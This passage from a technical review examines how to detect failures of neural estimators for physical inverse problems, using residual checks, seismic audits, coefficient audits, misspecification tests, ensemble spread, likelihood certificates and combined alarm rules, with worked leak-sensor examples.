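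In one set of simulations, the test caught every case in which the missing part added 32% to the leftover variance, but at that level the uncertainty ranges contained only 55% of the field. The test can't detect missing Gaussian variation that is equally strong in every direction, because that is indistinguishable from extra noise. It can also reject a harmless model, as it did on real topographic data in all four settings where the limited patterns did no damage. The test needs at least two leftover directions, so three sensors are not enough for two leaks.

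### Testing with the simulator that made the training data

A test hides all of these faults if it uses the same, or nearly the same, theory to generate synthetic data and to invert them. Researchers on inverse problems call this the "inverse crime", a term Wirgin defines in *The inverse crime*. Wirgin cites a standard reference in the field for the warning that the solver used to make the data should have "no connection to the inverse solver".

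When a residual check is tested on data simulated with its own forward model (the inverse crime), the first bracket, F_real(x) − F(x), is zero in every test case. The test therefore contains neither the false alarms that wrong physics would cause nor absorbed errors. The estimator that returns (11, 11) in a light wind returns (10, 10) in the test, because the simulated wind always agrees with the forward model.

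With a more realistic simulator, the developer can sort the test cases into four groups, by whether the physical model matches the simulator and whether the estimate is acceptable. Good estimates that fail the check because the physical model is wrong deserve particular attention, as do bad estimates that pass because their errors compensate for the model's.

### A seismic audit with withheld shots

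Kumar and colleagues designed an audit that tries to correct an estimator's uncertainty and reveal wrong physics at the same time. Six networks predict a map of underground wave speed, μ, along with an uncertainty σ for each cell. They do this by correcting the result of a conventional inversion. Conformal calibration on synthetic maps supplies a multiplier q̂ that makes the ranges μ ± q̂σ contain the true speed in 90% of cells. On a new kind of geology the ranges may be far too narrow, so the audit tests them against recordings that the inversion never used:

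1. Withhold some of the shots. The survey has 32, the inversion uses every second one, and the audit uses four of the others.
2. Generate 12 sample maps, v_i = μ + τ(q̂σ/1.645)ξ_i. Each ξ_i is a smooth random pattern with unit variance, and τ sets how far the samples spread. At τ = 1, the spread matches the original 90% ranges.
3. Simulate the withheld shots through every sample map, using the physics and source wave that the inversion assumed, and add noise at the level measured before the first wave arrives.
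4. Find the share of recorded values that lie between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the simulated ones. Call this share C(τ), and compute it for a range of widths τ.
5. Choose the largest τ whose C(τ) is within 0.005 of the highest value, and multiply the uncertainty ranges by it.

The coverage curve C(τ) rises at first because wider samples take in more of the recording, then falls once the sample maps differ so much that their waves no longer line up with the recorded ones. The position of the peak sets the width, and its height is a sign of whether the physics is right. If the simulator can't produce waves like the recorded ones, no width will bring C(τ) to its usual maximum.

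The main test used Marmousi-2, a 17-kilometre geological model that was not used in training or calibration. The networks lowered the error from 354 metres per second for the conventional inversion to 304, but their 90% ranges covered the true speed in only 42% of cells. Using the audit to choose the width gave 4.0, which raised coverage to 89%. A width of 4.24 would have given exactly 90%.

Kumar and colleagues summarise their robustness tests as coverage of 0.89 to 0.91 across eleven conditions, but their detailed results list eight audited conditions, six of them in that range. The table also includes a separate test in which they simulated the recordings with elastic physics, which includes the shear waves that real rock carries, and inverted the recordings with acoustic physics, which omits them.

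| Condition | Physics assumed | Peak height | Coverage after audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Right | 0.803 | 0.888 |
| 8 shots | Right | 0.803 | 0.886 |
| 4 shots | Right | 0.802 | 0.912 |
| Very little noise | Right | 0.799 | 0.859 |
| Heavy noise | Right | 0.783 | 0.971 |
| Source phase off by 90° | Wrong | 0.786 | 0.900 |
| Source frequency 30% too high | Wrong | 0.785 | 0.907 |
| Source frequency 30% too low | Wrong | 0.765 | 0.892 |
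| Elastic recordings, acoustic physics | Wrong | 0.71 | 0.83 |

The elastic test has the lowest peak by a wide margin, but smaller physical errors are harder to recognise. Heavy noise with the right physics gave a peak of 0.783, lower than the peaks for two of the three wrong source waves. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that peak height cleanly separates wrong physics from harmless disturbances. Kumar and colleagues suggest treating differences above 0.01 as meaningful, but a user following this rule would have mistaken the noise for wrong physics. The user could avoid that mistake by checking the noise level before the first arrival.

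Even so, the audit detected the effect of a wrong source wave, which the networks' own uncertainty did not reflect. With the wrong wave, the networks' error rose from 303 to between 332 and 337 metres per second, while their average σ stayed between 135 and 137 in every condition.

The audit failed to find the right width on two shorter sections, each 4 kilometres long. Over such short paths, changes in wave speed shift the arrival times too little to spoil the match, so the coverage curve flattened instead of peaking. The audit selected the largest width on its grid, and the resulting ranges covered at least 99% of cells but were too wide to be very useful. Peak heights on these sections were still lower for wrong source waves than for the reference. However, heavy noise, which had lowered the peak on the full line, raised it on these sections, from 0.753 to 0.799 on one of them. Noise and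 wrong physics together could therefore produce a peak of normal height.

Peak heights also depend on the settings. With 6 sample maps instead of 12, the reference peak fell to 0.675, and with 24 it rose to 0.857. It also differed between the full line and the short sections. A user in the field therefore needs to know what peak the right physics would produce for that survey, and would probably have to run simulations to find out.

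Marmousi-2 is synthetic. Except in the elastic test, the recordings, the inversion and the audit all used the same kind of acoustic simulation, so most of these results come from conditions close to an inverse crime. Kumar and colleagues propose a real marine survey as the next step, where borehole measurements would supply the true wave speed at a few places.

### Recovering the coefficient a network has learned

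When an estimator predicts a whole field, we can sometimes find out directly which physics the field obeys. The coefficient audit by McShannon and Dietrich, introduced earlier, does this for physics-informed networks.

From a residual of the form A − νB, the audit recovers the coefficient as ν̂ = AᵀB/BᵀB. For heat flow, A is the rate of change of temperature and B is its second derivative in space. The audit also measures how well the field obeys the equation with the recovered value:

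ρ = ‖A − ν̂B‖² / ‖A‖²

If a field has A = (2.1, 3.9, 6.0) and B = (1, 2, 3) at three points, then ν̂ is 1.99 and the normalised residual ρ is 0.0003, so the field satisfies a heat equation almost perfectly. If the documented ν is 1.5, the likely fault is the coefficient. If ρ were large, the network would not satisfy the equation for any ν, which would suggest poor training or an equation of the wrong form.

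To decide whether ν̂ differs from the documented value by more than chance, the audit divides the domain into 64 tiles and recomputes ν̂ on 400 random selections of tiles. It flags the network if the difference exceeds 2.576 times the standard deviation of the 400 results. On Burgers' equation, this rule gave 3 false alarms in 300. It caught every 2% error after an ordinary amount of training, but missed one of 12 networks after longer training.

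The ordinary training loss was a much worse guide than the normalised residual. For flow in a box with a moving lid, McShannon and Dietrich trained some networks at a Reynolds number of 600 but documented it as 400. Early in training, these networks had a lower average loss than the correct ones, 0.0063 against 0.0075. A higher Reynolds number means a lower viscosity, which shrinks one term of the residual even if the solution is no better. The normalised residual was higher for the wrong networks at every stage. The difference was within the variation between training runs early on, but by the end the residual was about four times as high for the wrong networks.

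The method can miss a wrong coefficient when that coefficient also shapes the network. The Córdoba–Córdoba–Fontelos equation is a simplified model whose solutions can become singular in finite time, at a rate λ that researchers want to find. The networks used for it have λ built into both their coordinates and their equation. When only the equation had the wrong rate, ν̂ (here λ̂) revealed about half of the error, but ρ was above its normal range even for an error of 0.2%. When both had the same wrong rate, the network was self-consistent, so the audit returned the wrong rate and ρ stayed in its normal range for errors of up to 2%. Users can detect these errors only if they know the right rate from another source.

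The leak estimate (11, 11) is a similar case because the estimator and the check share the same wrong assumption. The coefficient audit uses no measurements, so it can detect a mismatch between a network and its documentation, but not between the documentation and the real fluid. A network can also pass the audit with a poor solution. Correct networks for the box flow differed from a published benchmark by 10% to 63%, depending on the velocity component and the treatment of the lid.

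### Comparing real data with the training simulations

Another approach looks for wrong physics before the estimator gives an answer. It comes from amortized Bayesian inference, in which a network trains once on simulations and then returns a spread of plausible answers for any new data set. Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, test whether real data look like the simulations:

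1. A summary network compresses each data set into a short list of numbers, z. An extra term in training makes the summaries of simulated data follow a standard Gaussian distribution.
2. The user computes the summaries of the real data and measures how far their distribution is from that of the simulated ones.
3. The user repeats the calculation with simulated data in place of the real data, many times over, and takes the 95th percentile as the threshold.

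The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, whose square is

MMD² = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(w, w′)] − 2E[k(z, w)]

Here z and z′ are summaries of real data, w and w′ are summaries of simulated data, and k measures the similarity of two summaries. The distance is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

Schmitt and colleagues compared this distance with the actual error in the network's estimates, using a model of human reaction times. They contaminated 10% of the responses with fast guesses, slow responses caused by wandering attention, or both. The error column below gives the distance between the network's answers and those from Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a slow sampling method that computes the right answer for the assumed model.

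| Contamination | Error of the network's answers | Distance between summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| Fast and slow responses | 1.90 | 2.33 |
| Fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |

The distance put the four conditions in the right order, but whether it works depends on what the summaries contain. In a simpler example, the network estimated two averages from 100 noisy points. With two summaries, the distance detected a change in the distribution of the averages but missed a change in the spread of the points and contamination by a different kind of noise. With four summaries, it detected all of these. Two numbers are enough to estimate two averages, so a network with only two summaries can discard everything else about the data. Because it discarded that information, the undetected changes did little harm to its estimates, while the network with four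 summaries made larger errors.

The test also needs enough data. Schmitt and colleagues simulated COVID-19 outbreaks with three altered models and measured how often the test detected the alterations. With five outbreaks, it almost always did. With one, it detected the three alterations 99.8%, 79% and 63% of the time. Germany's real case numbers from spring 2020 passed the test, and they concluded that the model was well specified for that period. That conclusion seems too strong, because the German data cover only one outbreak, and with one outbreak the test would miss one of the three alterations more than a third of the time.

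An alarm from this test shows that the data differ from the training simulations, but not why. Leaks stronger than any in training would trigger it even if the forward model were perfect. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore, 2025) uses many real observations without known answers to learn an explicit model of the simulator's error together with the estimates. This improved results on several benchmarks where the simulator was wrong. It can't remove the ambiguity, though, because many observations with background methane of 3.9 would still look very similar to many observations of stronger leaks.

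### An order for the diagnosis

After an alarm, it makes sense to start with tests that need only a computer and leave site visits until last.

**A classical refit** searches for the answer that minimises S, using the same readings and forward model but not the estimator. One search is rarely enough for a nonlinear model. *AdjointFlow* (Hanold, Boffi and colleagues, 2026) explains that problems involving waves often have many spurious local minima, where a search stops even though a better answer exists elsewhere, so the result depends on the starting point. Kazlauskaite adds that a search stuck in a local minimum can leave a patterned residual even when the physics is right. The user should therefore start from the estimator's answer and from several other points far apart, and keep the result with the lowest residual. The user should also check that each search has converged. *Amortized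 Bayesian Workflow* (2024), which includes conventional sampling, has a separate diagnostic for whether the sampler has converged.

In a comparison of residuals, the threshold on S must be lower for a refit than for the estimator (3.84 instead of 7.81 in the leak example), because the refit minimises S.

| Estimator's residual | Refit's residual | Answers | What this suggests | What remains uncertain |
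|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Near the floor | Different | The estimator failed | The refit may have absorbed a physical error |
| Large | Large | Similar | The physics or an instrument is wrong | The assumed noise may be too low, or every search may have stopped early |
| Large | Large | Different | The physics or an instrument is wrong, and the estimator may have failed too | Neither answer is reliable |
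| Near the floor | Near the floor | Different | The readings can't decide between the answers | Either answer may be right |
| Near the floor | Near the floor | Similar | There is no sign of a fault | Both may have absorbed the same physical error |

The estimate (8, 8) belongs in the first row because the refit lowers its score from 4,563 to 2.7. The gain error belongs in the second row because the refit moves the strengths only from (10, 10) to (10.2, 10.2), and the score is still about 64.

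A wrong physical model can make the estimator fail too, so a disagreement between the estimator and the refit does not prove that the estimator alone is at fault. In the reaction-time experiment, the network and MCMC agreed when the model was right and disagreed when it was wrong, so the wrong model caused the disagreement. This is the failure on unfamiliar data that *BayesFlow 2* describes. The third row may therefore be common in practice.

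A poor refit isn't conclusive either. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, conventional inversion with a wrong source wave produced a map slightly further from the truth than the one it started with. But even with the right physics, it improved on the starting map by only 4%, because the recordings lacked fine detail and the team limited the number of iterations.

With enough sensors, the residual that remains after the best refit can show where the fault is. With three sensors and two leaks, leaving out any one sensor lets the other two fit perfectly, so the user can't tell which sensor is faulty. Adding the fourth sensor from the previous section, which reads s1 + 0.2 s2, solves this. With the gain error on sensor 3 and no other noise, refitting with each sensor left out in turn gives scores of 51 without sensor 1, 43 without sensor 2, 64 without sensor 4 and zero without sensor 3. Sensor 3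 is therefore the one that disagrees with the rest. This doesn't show that the instrument is broken, since a storage tank that blocks the wind at that spot could have the same effect.

Patterns across many cases are more informative. A gain error grows in proportion to the reading, while background methane adds about the same amount whether the leaks are strong or weak. An error in the wind model should change with the weather. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a term for model error when the residuals after fitting vary smoothly with the experimental conditions, or when predictions get worse under new conditions. Kazlauskaite cautions that a pattern doesn't uniquely identify its physical cause, and an error unlike the patterns in the test will go unnoticed.

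To check for a faulty sensor, the operator can expose each sensor to a gas of known concentration, or swap sensor 3 with sensor 1. If the large residual moves with the sensor after a swap, the sensor is at fault. If it stays at the same location, the forward model is probably wrong there.

To test the physical model, the user can first rerun the check with a better simulator, such as one with a finer grid or elastic waves. If the forward model is a trained network, the user can instead run the physical calculation it replaced. If the residual disappears, that suggests the old forward model was wrong, though a more flexible simulator may also fit the readings for the wrong reasons.

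A controlled release is stronger evidence because the true answer is known. In the light-wind example, the readings would rise by 10% more than the forward model predicts for the released gas. The reference gas shows whether the sensors share a calibration error. If they don't, the wind model is the likely cause of the extra rise. In the background example, the rise would match the prediction, and the remaining 3.9 could come from stronger leaks or from outside the site. A sensor upwind of both leaks would show which.

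A release on a calm day does little to test the model in gusty weather. The 2020 electrophysiology paper recommends choosing validation data that are far from the fitting data and match the model's intended conditions of use as closely as possible. For the gas site, that means repeating the release in the kind of weather that set off the alarm.

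## Combining the residual with other warning signals

The residual misses errors that barely affect the readings, and it can't distinguish a bad estimate from a bad forward model. Other warning signals don't use the forward model, so they can catch some errors that the residual misses. Some compare several estimators, and others compare a new case with the training data. These signals don't need ground truth in use, but they miss some errors too.

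### Disagreement among separately trained estimators

An ensemble is a group of estimators, often five, with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Given the same input, they return slightly different answers, f_1 to f_K. The user takes the average, f̄, as the estimate and the standard deviation, called the ensemble spread, as the warning signal.

The spread measures only part of the error. If the true value is f*, then

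(1/K) Σ (f_k − f*)² = (f̄ − f*)² + (1/K) Σ (f_k − f̄)²

The left side is the average squared error of the individual estimators, and the last term is the squared spread. The user can compute the spread but not the middle term, which is the squared error of the estimate. Suppose a leak has strength 10, and five estimators trained on leaks up to 8 return 7.8, 7.9, 8.0, 8.1 and 8.2. The spread is only 0.14, but the average is 2 too low because all five have the same bias. The residual would easily reveal this error.

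The spread can also reveal errors that the residual misses. If one estimator returns (12, 8) for the two leaks and another returns (9, 11), both estimates nearly reproduce the readings, but they disagree about which leak is stronger.

NVIDIA's *Uncertainty Quantification*, a guide to its PhysicsNeMo software, warns that the spread can stay narrow on inputs unlike any in training, because the calculation makes no reference to the training inputs. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) recommends testing whether the spread responds to unfamiliar cases before relying on it.

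How well the spread of an ensemble's predictions tracks its error varies widely across physics problems. In *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026), a study of fusion plasmas, the error rose steadily with the spread of five networks, but error intervals based on that spread were too narrow for the most unusual plasmas. An ensemble in *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) followed the general trend but was overconfident at the edge of its training data. *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* (2026) found almost no correlation between spread and error for some combinations of model and data set.

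*A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates* (2026) retracts an earlier correlation of 0.69 between the ensemble's spread and its error, which came from scoring the ensemble before one of its networks had finished training. With every network fully trained, the correlation on ordinary cases was about zero. The errors on those cases were all about the same size, so there was little to rank, and the paper uses the spread only to detect unfamiliar inputs.

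The spread also tends to understate the size of the error. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of robot motion, the squared error was 2.6 times what the spread implied for five independently trained networks, and 7.6 times for five networks that shared some layers. Calibration can correct the scale on familiar cases, but the correction may not hold after a shift. NVIDIA suggests dividing the growth in spread by the growth in error. If a shift makes the error ten times as large and the spread three times as large, the ratio is 0.3, and the calibrated intervals are far too narrow.

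Ensembles also work for estimators that return many plausible answers. Xu, Sato and Li (2026), in *Active Diffusion-Based Inference for Ill-Posed Inverse Problems under Incomplete Priors*, trained four models on points within 2 of the origin to recover x and y from a noisy reading of x² + y². For a reading of 4, all four models returned points around the correct circle, and the average distance between their distributions was 0.12. That distance rose to 3.00 for a reading of 25, which is well outside the training range.

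The residual would also flag points away from the correct circle in this toy problem. But every point on the circle fits the reading, so a model that returned points from only one side would pass the residual check. Comparing its points with those from the other models could reveal the missing answers.

An ensemble of five networks needs five training runs and five predictions per case. Some versions need less computation because they save several copies of one network during a single training run. NVIDIA cautions that these copies are more alike than separately trained networks, which narrows the spread of their predictions without making them more accurate.

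### The likelihood of the input and prediction together

*Towards a Certificate of Trust* (Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler, 2025) measures how typical the input and prediction are as a pair. It uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples.

1. Train the diffusion model on pairs of inputs and correct outputs.
2. For a new input, run the estimator to get a prediction.
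3. Use the diffusion model to calculate the log-likelihood of the new pair.
4. Flag the case if this value is more than 1.5 standard deviations below the median for a small set of training cases.

The third step follows the pair, z, as the model gradually transforms it into noise:

log p_0(z_0) = log p_T(z_T) − ∫₀ᵀ ½σ_t² ∇·s(z_t, t) dt

Here σ_t is the noise level and s is the learned direction in which the likelihood rises fastest. The first term on the right measures how typical the resulting noise is. The integral corrects for how much the transformation stretches or compresses the space around the pair.

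If the scores of ordinary cases are Gaussian, the rule in step 4 flags 6.7% of them. A conformal threshold would give more control over this rate.

Raonić and colleagues counted a prediction as bad if its error exceeded the 95th percentile of errors on the training cases used to set the threshold. For the brain scans, they used the 90th percentile and flagged cases whose likelihood was as little as 0.25 standard deviations below the median. The table gives percentages of all test cases.

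| Test | Correct decisions | Bad predictions accepted | Good predictions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waves | 85.5% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Fluid flow, one type of starting state in training | 99.4% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Fluid flow, three types in training | 94.7% | 0.9% | 4.4% |
| Humidity forecasts | 95.6% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Brain tumour outlines | 74.3% | 7.7% | 18.0% |

Some of these decisions were easy. The humidity model was trained on data from South America, and the method flagged every case from Africa and Asia, where the forecasts were poor. The wave test is harder because its test conditions overlapped with the training conditions.

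The likelihood of the input alone worked much worse. In the fluid-flow test with three training types, one type had the highest input likelihood but large errors, because the estimator had seen too few examples to learn such complicated flows. The likelihood of the pair flagged these cases. However, the team set the threshold using only the other two types. Someone who didn't already know that the complicated type was difficult might have included it and obtained a more lenient threshold.

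A featureless prediction can also receive too high a likelihood. Most pixels in a brain scan contain no tumour, so the team added noise to the uninformative pixels when training the diffusion model. When they tested the method without this step, it gave high likelihoods to predictions that missed the tumour entirely. Similarly, a uniform stream of air has a low equation residual even when it is the wrong prediction.

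The method needs no physical equations, so it can check estimators where no good forward model exists. But it may reject a correct answer to an unfamiliar problem. For example, if an estimator trained on leaks up to 8 correctly returns (12, 12), the pair has a low likelihood even though the residual is near its floor. The method would also wrongly accept an estimate of two equal leaks when the real leaks are unequal but the sensors measure only their total.

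The likelihoods require substantial computation. In the wave test, the diffusion model had 22.2 million parameters, about as many as the estimator. Scoring a case requires solving the equation above numerically, with 32 random samples to approximate the term ∇·s. The likelihoods also can't be used to choose between estimators, because one wave estimator had higher likelihoods than two others but larger errors.

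Raonić and colleagues could also use correct answers for about 64 test cases to fit an exponential curve that estimates the error from the likelihood. The curve is specific to the conditions those test cases came from.

### Stability when the measurements change

Kim and Fridovich-Keil reconstruct the same object from different random sets of measurements and compare the results. They tested this on simulated X-ray scans of handwritten digits, with a reconstruction method trained only on zeros. They scanned each of 100 test images ten times, using a different random set of angles each time. The ten reconstructions varied less for zeros than for other digits, particularly when each scan had only 11 angles. The reconstructions of other digits also had larger errors.

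This is a toy problem. The results are averages for each digit, so they don't give a detection rate for single images. The team simulated ten complete sets of measurements for each image, but a hospital with one scan would have to divide its measurements into smaller subsets, which would make every reconstruction harder.

The leak example shows how noise can cause a false alarm. With readings of 19.1, 19.1 and 19.9, sensors 1 and 3 alone give strengths of (11.9, 8.0), while sensors 2 and 3 give (8.0, 11.9). The total is 19.9 both times, but the individual strengths differ greatly because a little noise can shift estimated strength from one leak to the other, even when the sensors and physics are working normally. An estimator that always returned (8, 8) would be perfectly stable even though its answer was badly wrong.

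The signal can be used on a single case without a calibration set, but setting a threshold with a known false alarm rate would require one. It requires one reconstruction per subset, ten in this test. It can't detect changes that no measurement records.

### Disagreement over a batch

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, look for signs that a classifier has become less accurate across a whole batch. Their method, D3M, trains a classifier whose last layer can produce many slightly different versions of each prediction. For a batch of m cases, the score is

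φ = max_k (number of cases where version k disagrees with the main prediction) / m

To set the threshold, the user draws many batches of the same size from held-out familiar data and calculates φ for each. With a planned false alarm rate of 10%, the alarm fires when the φ of a new batch reaches the 90th percentile of these values. Once the threshold is set, the check needs only ordinary predictions and random draws from the last layer, so the user doesn't have to keep the training data.

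The table gives the share of deteriorated batches that D3M detected, with the standard deviation over ten runs.

| Data | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records | 38% ± 19 | 25% ± 28 | 69% ± 33 |
| Photographs | 40% ± 10 | 45% ± 10 | 74% ± 12 |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 89% ± 20 | 93% ± 5 | 99% ± 2 |

The heart disease results varied so much between runs that one trained monitor might work well and another poorly. In a separate test on hospital records, accuracy barely changed over time and D3M raised few false alarms, so a change in the date or the mix of patients was usually not enough on its own to trigger an alarm.

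All of these tests involved classification. For physical quantities, the user could treat two estimates as disagreeing when they differ by more than a set tolerance, but the published results don't show how well that would work. A batch alarm also doesn't identify which cases are bad. It is best suited to detecting a gradual decline, and it could run alongside a count of residual alarms.

| Signal | What it judges | Main extra cost | Example of an error it misses | Evidence |
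|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | One case | A forward calculation or derivatives | Strength moved between leaks | Several physical problems |
| Ensemble spread | One case | Several trained estimators | A bias they all share | Several physical problems, with mixed results |
| Likelihood of input and prediction | One case | A trained diffusion model | A typical answer that is wrong this time | Simulations, weather and medical scans |
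| Stability across measurements | One case | Repeated reconstruction | A stable bias | Handwritten digits |
| Disagreement over a batch | A batch | Many versions of the last layer | A few bad cases among many good ones | Classification only |

### The residual and the ensemble on the same wing flows

Jabbary and Ghanavati tested the residual on 200 ordinary wing flows, where it detected the worst tenth of predictions with an AUROC of 0.871. The spread of the five Transolver networks' predictions had an AUROC of 0.894 on the same task, and combining the two signals by rank raised it to 0.905.

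These differences are small for a test with only 20 bad cases. Each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.05, although comparing the scores on the same cases makes their differences somewhat more certain. The gain was clearer when the team rejected the 10% of cases with the highest scores. Adding the spread then raised the achieved share of the possible improvement from 67% to 91%. Much of this gain may come from the spread, since it had a higher AUROC alone than the residual did.

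The residual audit and the five-network ensemble differ far more in computing time than in accuracy. The audit took 1.13 milliseconds per case. Running five networks took 10.1 seconds, 4.86 times as long as the 2.1 seconds for one. The extra 8 seconds is about 7,000 times as long as the audit took, and the ensemble also needs four more training runs.

Even so, 8 seconds is short compared with the 25 minutes that a conventional simulation takes on 16 processor cores. When flagged cases go to such a simulation, the ensemble saves time overall if it prevents one unnecessary simulation in about 190 cases. This estimate ignores training time and the difference in hardware. Averaging the five networks also reduced the mean squared error in horizontal velocity from 0.133 to 0.077.

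Two networks may be enough for ranking. Jabbary and Ghanavati tried every subset of two to five networks, and the combined AUROC stayed between 0.905 and 0.912. A second network adds only about 2 seconds per case. A larger ensemble helped more with error intervals, because the spread of two networks was much less informative about the size of the error. All the subsets came from the same five networks, so the result needs to be repeated with new networks.

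Running two networks on every case would be safer than running the ensemble only on cases with a fairly high residual. The second approach could save time, but it would skip the cases where the ensemble is most useful, in which the residual is low and the networks disagree.

These tests didn't cover unfamiliar conditions, where ensemble spread is least predictable. Before adopting an ensemble, the user should repeat the comparison on cases from such conditions where the errors are known.

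### Three ways to combine scores

The residual and the spread have different units, so adding them makes little sense. One solution is to convert each score to a percentile among reference cases and average the percentiles. The user then sets a conformal threshold on the average, using a second set of acceptable cases. This brings the false alarm rate back to the planned 5%, whether or not the two signals are related.

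Averaging the two percentiles can hide a very strong warning. If the percentiles are independent in good cases, a threshold of 84 on the average flags 5% of those cases. A case with the highest possible residual is then flagged only if its spread is above the 68th percentile, so the five leak estimators that all returned about 8 could escape detection. Using the larger percentile as the combined score avoids this, and the user can calibrate it in the same way.

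Fixed weights can have a similar effect. For their map of trustworthy regions, Jabbary and Ghanavati scale both signals from 0 to 1 and calculate 0.6 × residual + 0.4 × spread. A cell turns red when the sum exceeds 0.45, so the residual alone can turn a cell red but the spread alone can't.

A second option is to keep separate alarms. Consider the earlier example of 10,000 estimates, 100 of them bad. Suppose the residual catches 80% of bad estimates, the ensemble catches 60%, and each flags 5% of good ones. If the two alarms are independent, the results are:

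| Rule | Bad estimates caught | Good estimates flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual only | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Either alarm | 92 | 965 | 9% |
| Both alarms | 48 | 25 | 66% |

Flagging an estimate when either alarm goes off catches more errors than one alarm alone but nearly doubles the false alarms. Requiring both alarms removes most false alarms but misses more than half of the bad estimates. In practice, difficult cases often trigger both alarms, so the user should count the combined alarms on calibration cases. Keeping the alarms separate also helps with diagnosis, because a high residual when the estimators agree closely suggests a shared bias or an error in the physical model.

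The third option is to fit a classifier to cases with known errors. With S for the residual score, D for the ensemble spread and P for the probability of a bad estimate, a simple version is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = b_0 + b_1 ln S + b_2 ln D

Fitting the weights b_0, b_1 and b_2 can produce the best ranking if there are enough bad cases and future errors resemble them. A cut-off of P = 0.5 doesn't guarantee any particular false alarm rate, especially if the training set contains a higher proportion of failures than occurs in practice. The user should set the threshold on acceptable cases that were not used for fitting.

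A larger classifier can perform poorly when labels are scarce. Raonić and colleagues trained one on the full inputs and predictions of 112 labelled test cases. Its average accuracy was 61.7%, compared with 89.9% for their likelihood method, which used no labelled test cases. When the tests covered several kinds of data, the classifier was trained on only half of those kinds, so it also had to recognise unfamiliar failures. A formula with three weights needs far less data, but its weights can still be wrong after the data shift.

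With few labelled failures, using the larger percentile or separate alarms seems safer than fitting a classifier. A classifier becomes more attractive once the user has dozens of labelled failures from realistic conditions.

### Checks available in PhysicsNeMo

PhysicsNeMo provides tools for several of these checks. NVIDIA's *Guardrails* describes an input check that reduces a three-dimensional shape to 22 numbers, such as its size, position and surface area, and measures how unusual they are compared with the training shapes. With the example settings, the check gives a warning above the 99th percentile and rejects a shape above the 99.9th.

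The software calculates these percentiles from its training shapes, so they are not guaranteed false alarm rates. A conformal threshold with a 0.1% false alarm rate would need at least 999 separate calibration shapes.

Another check runs inside the estimator and compares its internal representation of a shape with those of the nearest training examples. By default, it issues a warning when the average distance exceeds 1.5 times a high percentile of the distances seen in training. The estimator still returns its prediction, so the user has to arrange for a person or program to act on the warning.

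After the prediction, sample workflows calculate the continuity and momentum residuals and the variance across several predictions. Those predictions can come from different saved networks or from different meshes of the same shape. Variance across meshes measures how sensitive the prediction is to the way the user represents the shape, so it doesn't replace an ensemble of separately trained networks.

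NVIDIA explains that an input check can miss failures in later layers of the network, and that a low residual doesn't prove the prediction is correct. The company labels its guardrails experimental and lets users choose which checks to run. Users who run several checks need a shared limit on false alarms, because an input check with a 1% false-alarm rate and two output checks with 5% rates could together flag up to 11% of acceptable cases.

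## What to do when the alarm fires

When the alarm fires, the user's main options are to withhold the estimate, take more measurements, run a classical solver, refine the estimate or retrain the estimator. A classical solver works directly from the physics, for example by simulating the flow or searching for the best-fitting leak strengths.

### Choosing a response

| Response | When it fits | What it leaves unsolved |
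|---|---|---|
| Withhold the estimate | A wrong answer would do more harm than a missing one | The user still has no answer |
| Take more measurements | Noise is high, or several answers fit the readings | The forward model may be wrong |
| Run a classical solver | The user trusts the physics and has time | The readings may not determine the answer |
| Refine the estimate | The physics is accurate and the estimate is already close | Errors that barely affect the residual remain |
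| Retrain the estimator | Many alarms share a cause, and that cause is the estimator | The current case still needs an answer |

The right response depends on what caused the alarm, so diagnosis should come first. If there is no time for that, withholding the estimate is usually safest, but an operator must not treat a missing estimate as a report of no leak.

Sometimes the operator needs to withhold only part of an estimate. In the leak example, the estimate (12, 8) fails the 5% threshold. The error estimated from the weighted residuals is −0.03 for the total, with an uncertainty of 0.06, and 4 for the difference between the leaks. The operator could report total emissions of 20 and withhold the split between the leaks. Adding the fourth sensor described earlier would show that the split is wrong. Both steps depend on the forward model being right.

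Checking flagged predictions with a classical solver is practical if the alarm flags only a small share of them. At 25 minutes per simulation, checking 100 of 1,000 wing predictions takes about 42 hours, compared with 417 hours for all of them. Jabbary and Ghanavati planned such a fallback, but their software has no solver connected and only reports which region it would send to one.

The estimator can be retrained on the solver's answers to flagged cases, but it will then also learn any error in the solver's physics. The training set also needs ordinary cases, or the estimator may get worse at them.

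### Switching from estimation to search

Kang and colleagues' Self-Validated Physics-Embedding Network is an early system that responds to its own alarm. It accepts a network's estimate if the simulated measurement matches the real one closely enough. Otherwise, it uses optimisation to search for an estimate that matches better.

Such a search usually follows the slope of the error score, but many forward models don't provide slopes. The system therefore trains a second network, during the search, to predict the score of any estimate. Each iteration has four steps:

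1. Run the forward model on the current estimate, on a slightly altered copy and on a random guess, and record the three scores.
2. Update the second network to predict the recorded scores.
3. Adjust the estimator to lower the score that the second network predicts.
4. Get a new estimate from the adjusted estimator, and stop if its actual score is below the threshold.

Kang and colleagues tested the system on carbon dioxide spectra. They trained the estimator on simulated absorption spectra of gas between 600 and 2,000 K, then gave it spectra from other conditions.

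| Test spectrum | True temperature | First estimate | Final estimate | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colder gas | 300 K | 1,856 K | 296 K | 588 |
| Hotter gas | 3,000 K | 1,852 K | 3,042 K | 111 |
| Colder gas, different wavelengths | 300 K | 988 K | 311 K | 245 |
| Colder gas, wider range of wavelengths | 300 K | 4,800 K | 283 K | 441 |
| Hotter gas, emitted light | 3,000 K | 4,800 K | 2,977 K | 602 |
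| Gas simulated with different software | 1,500 K | 1,500 K | 1,370 K | 971 |

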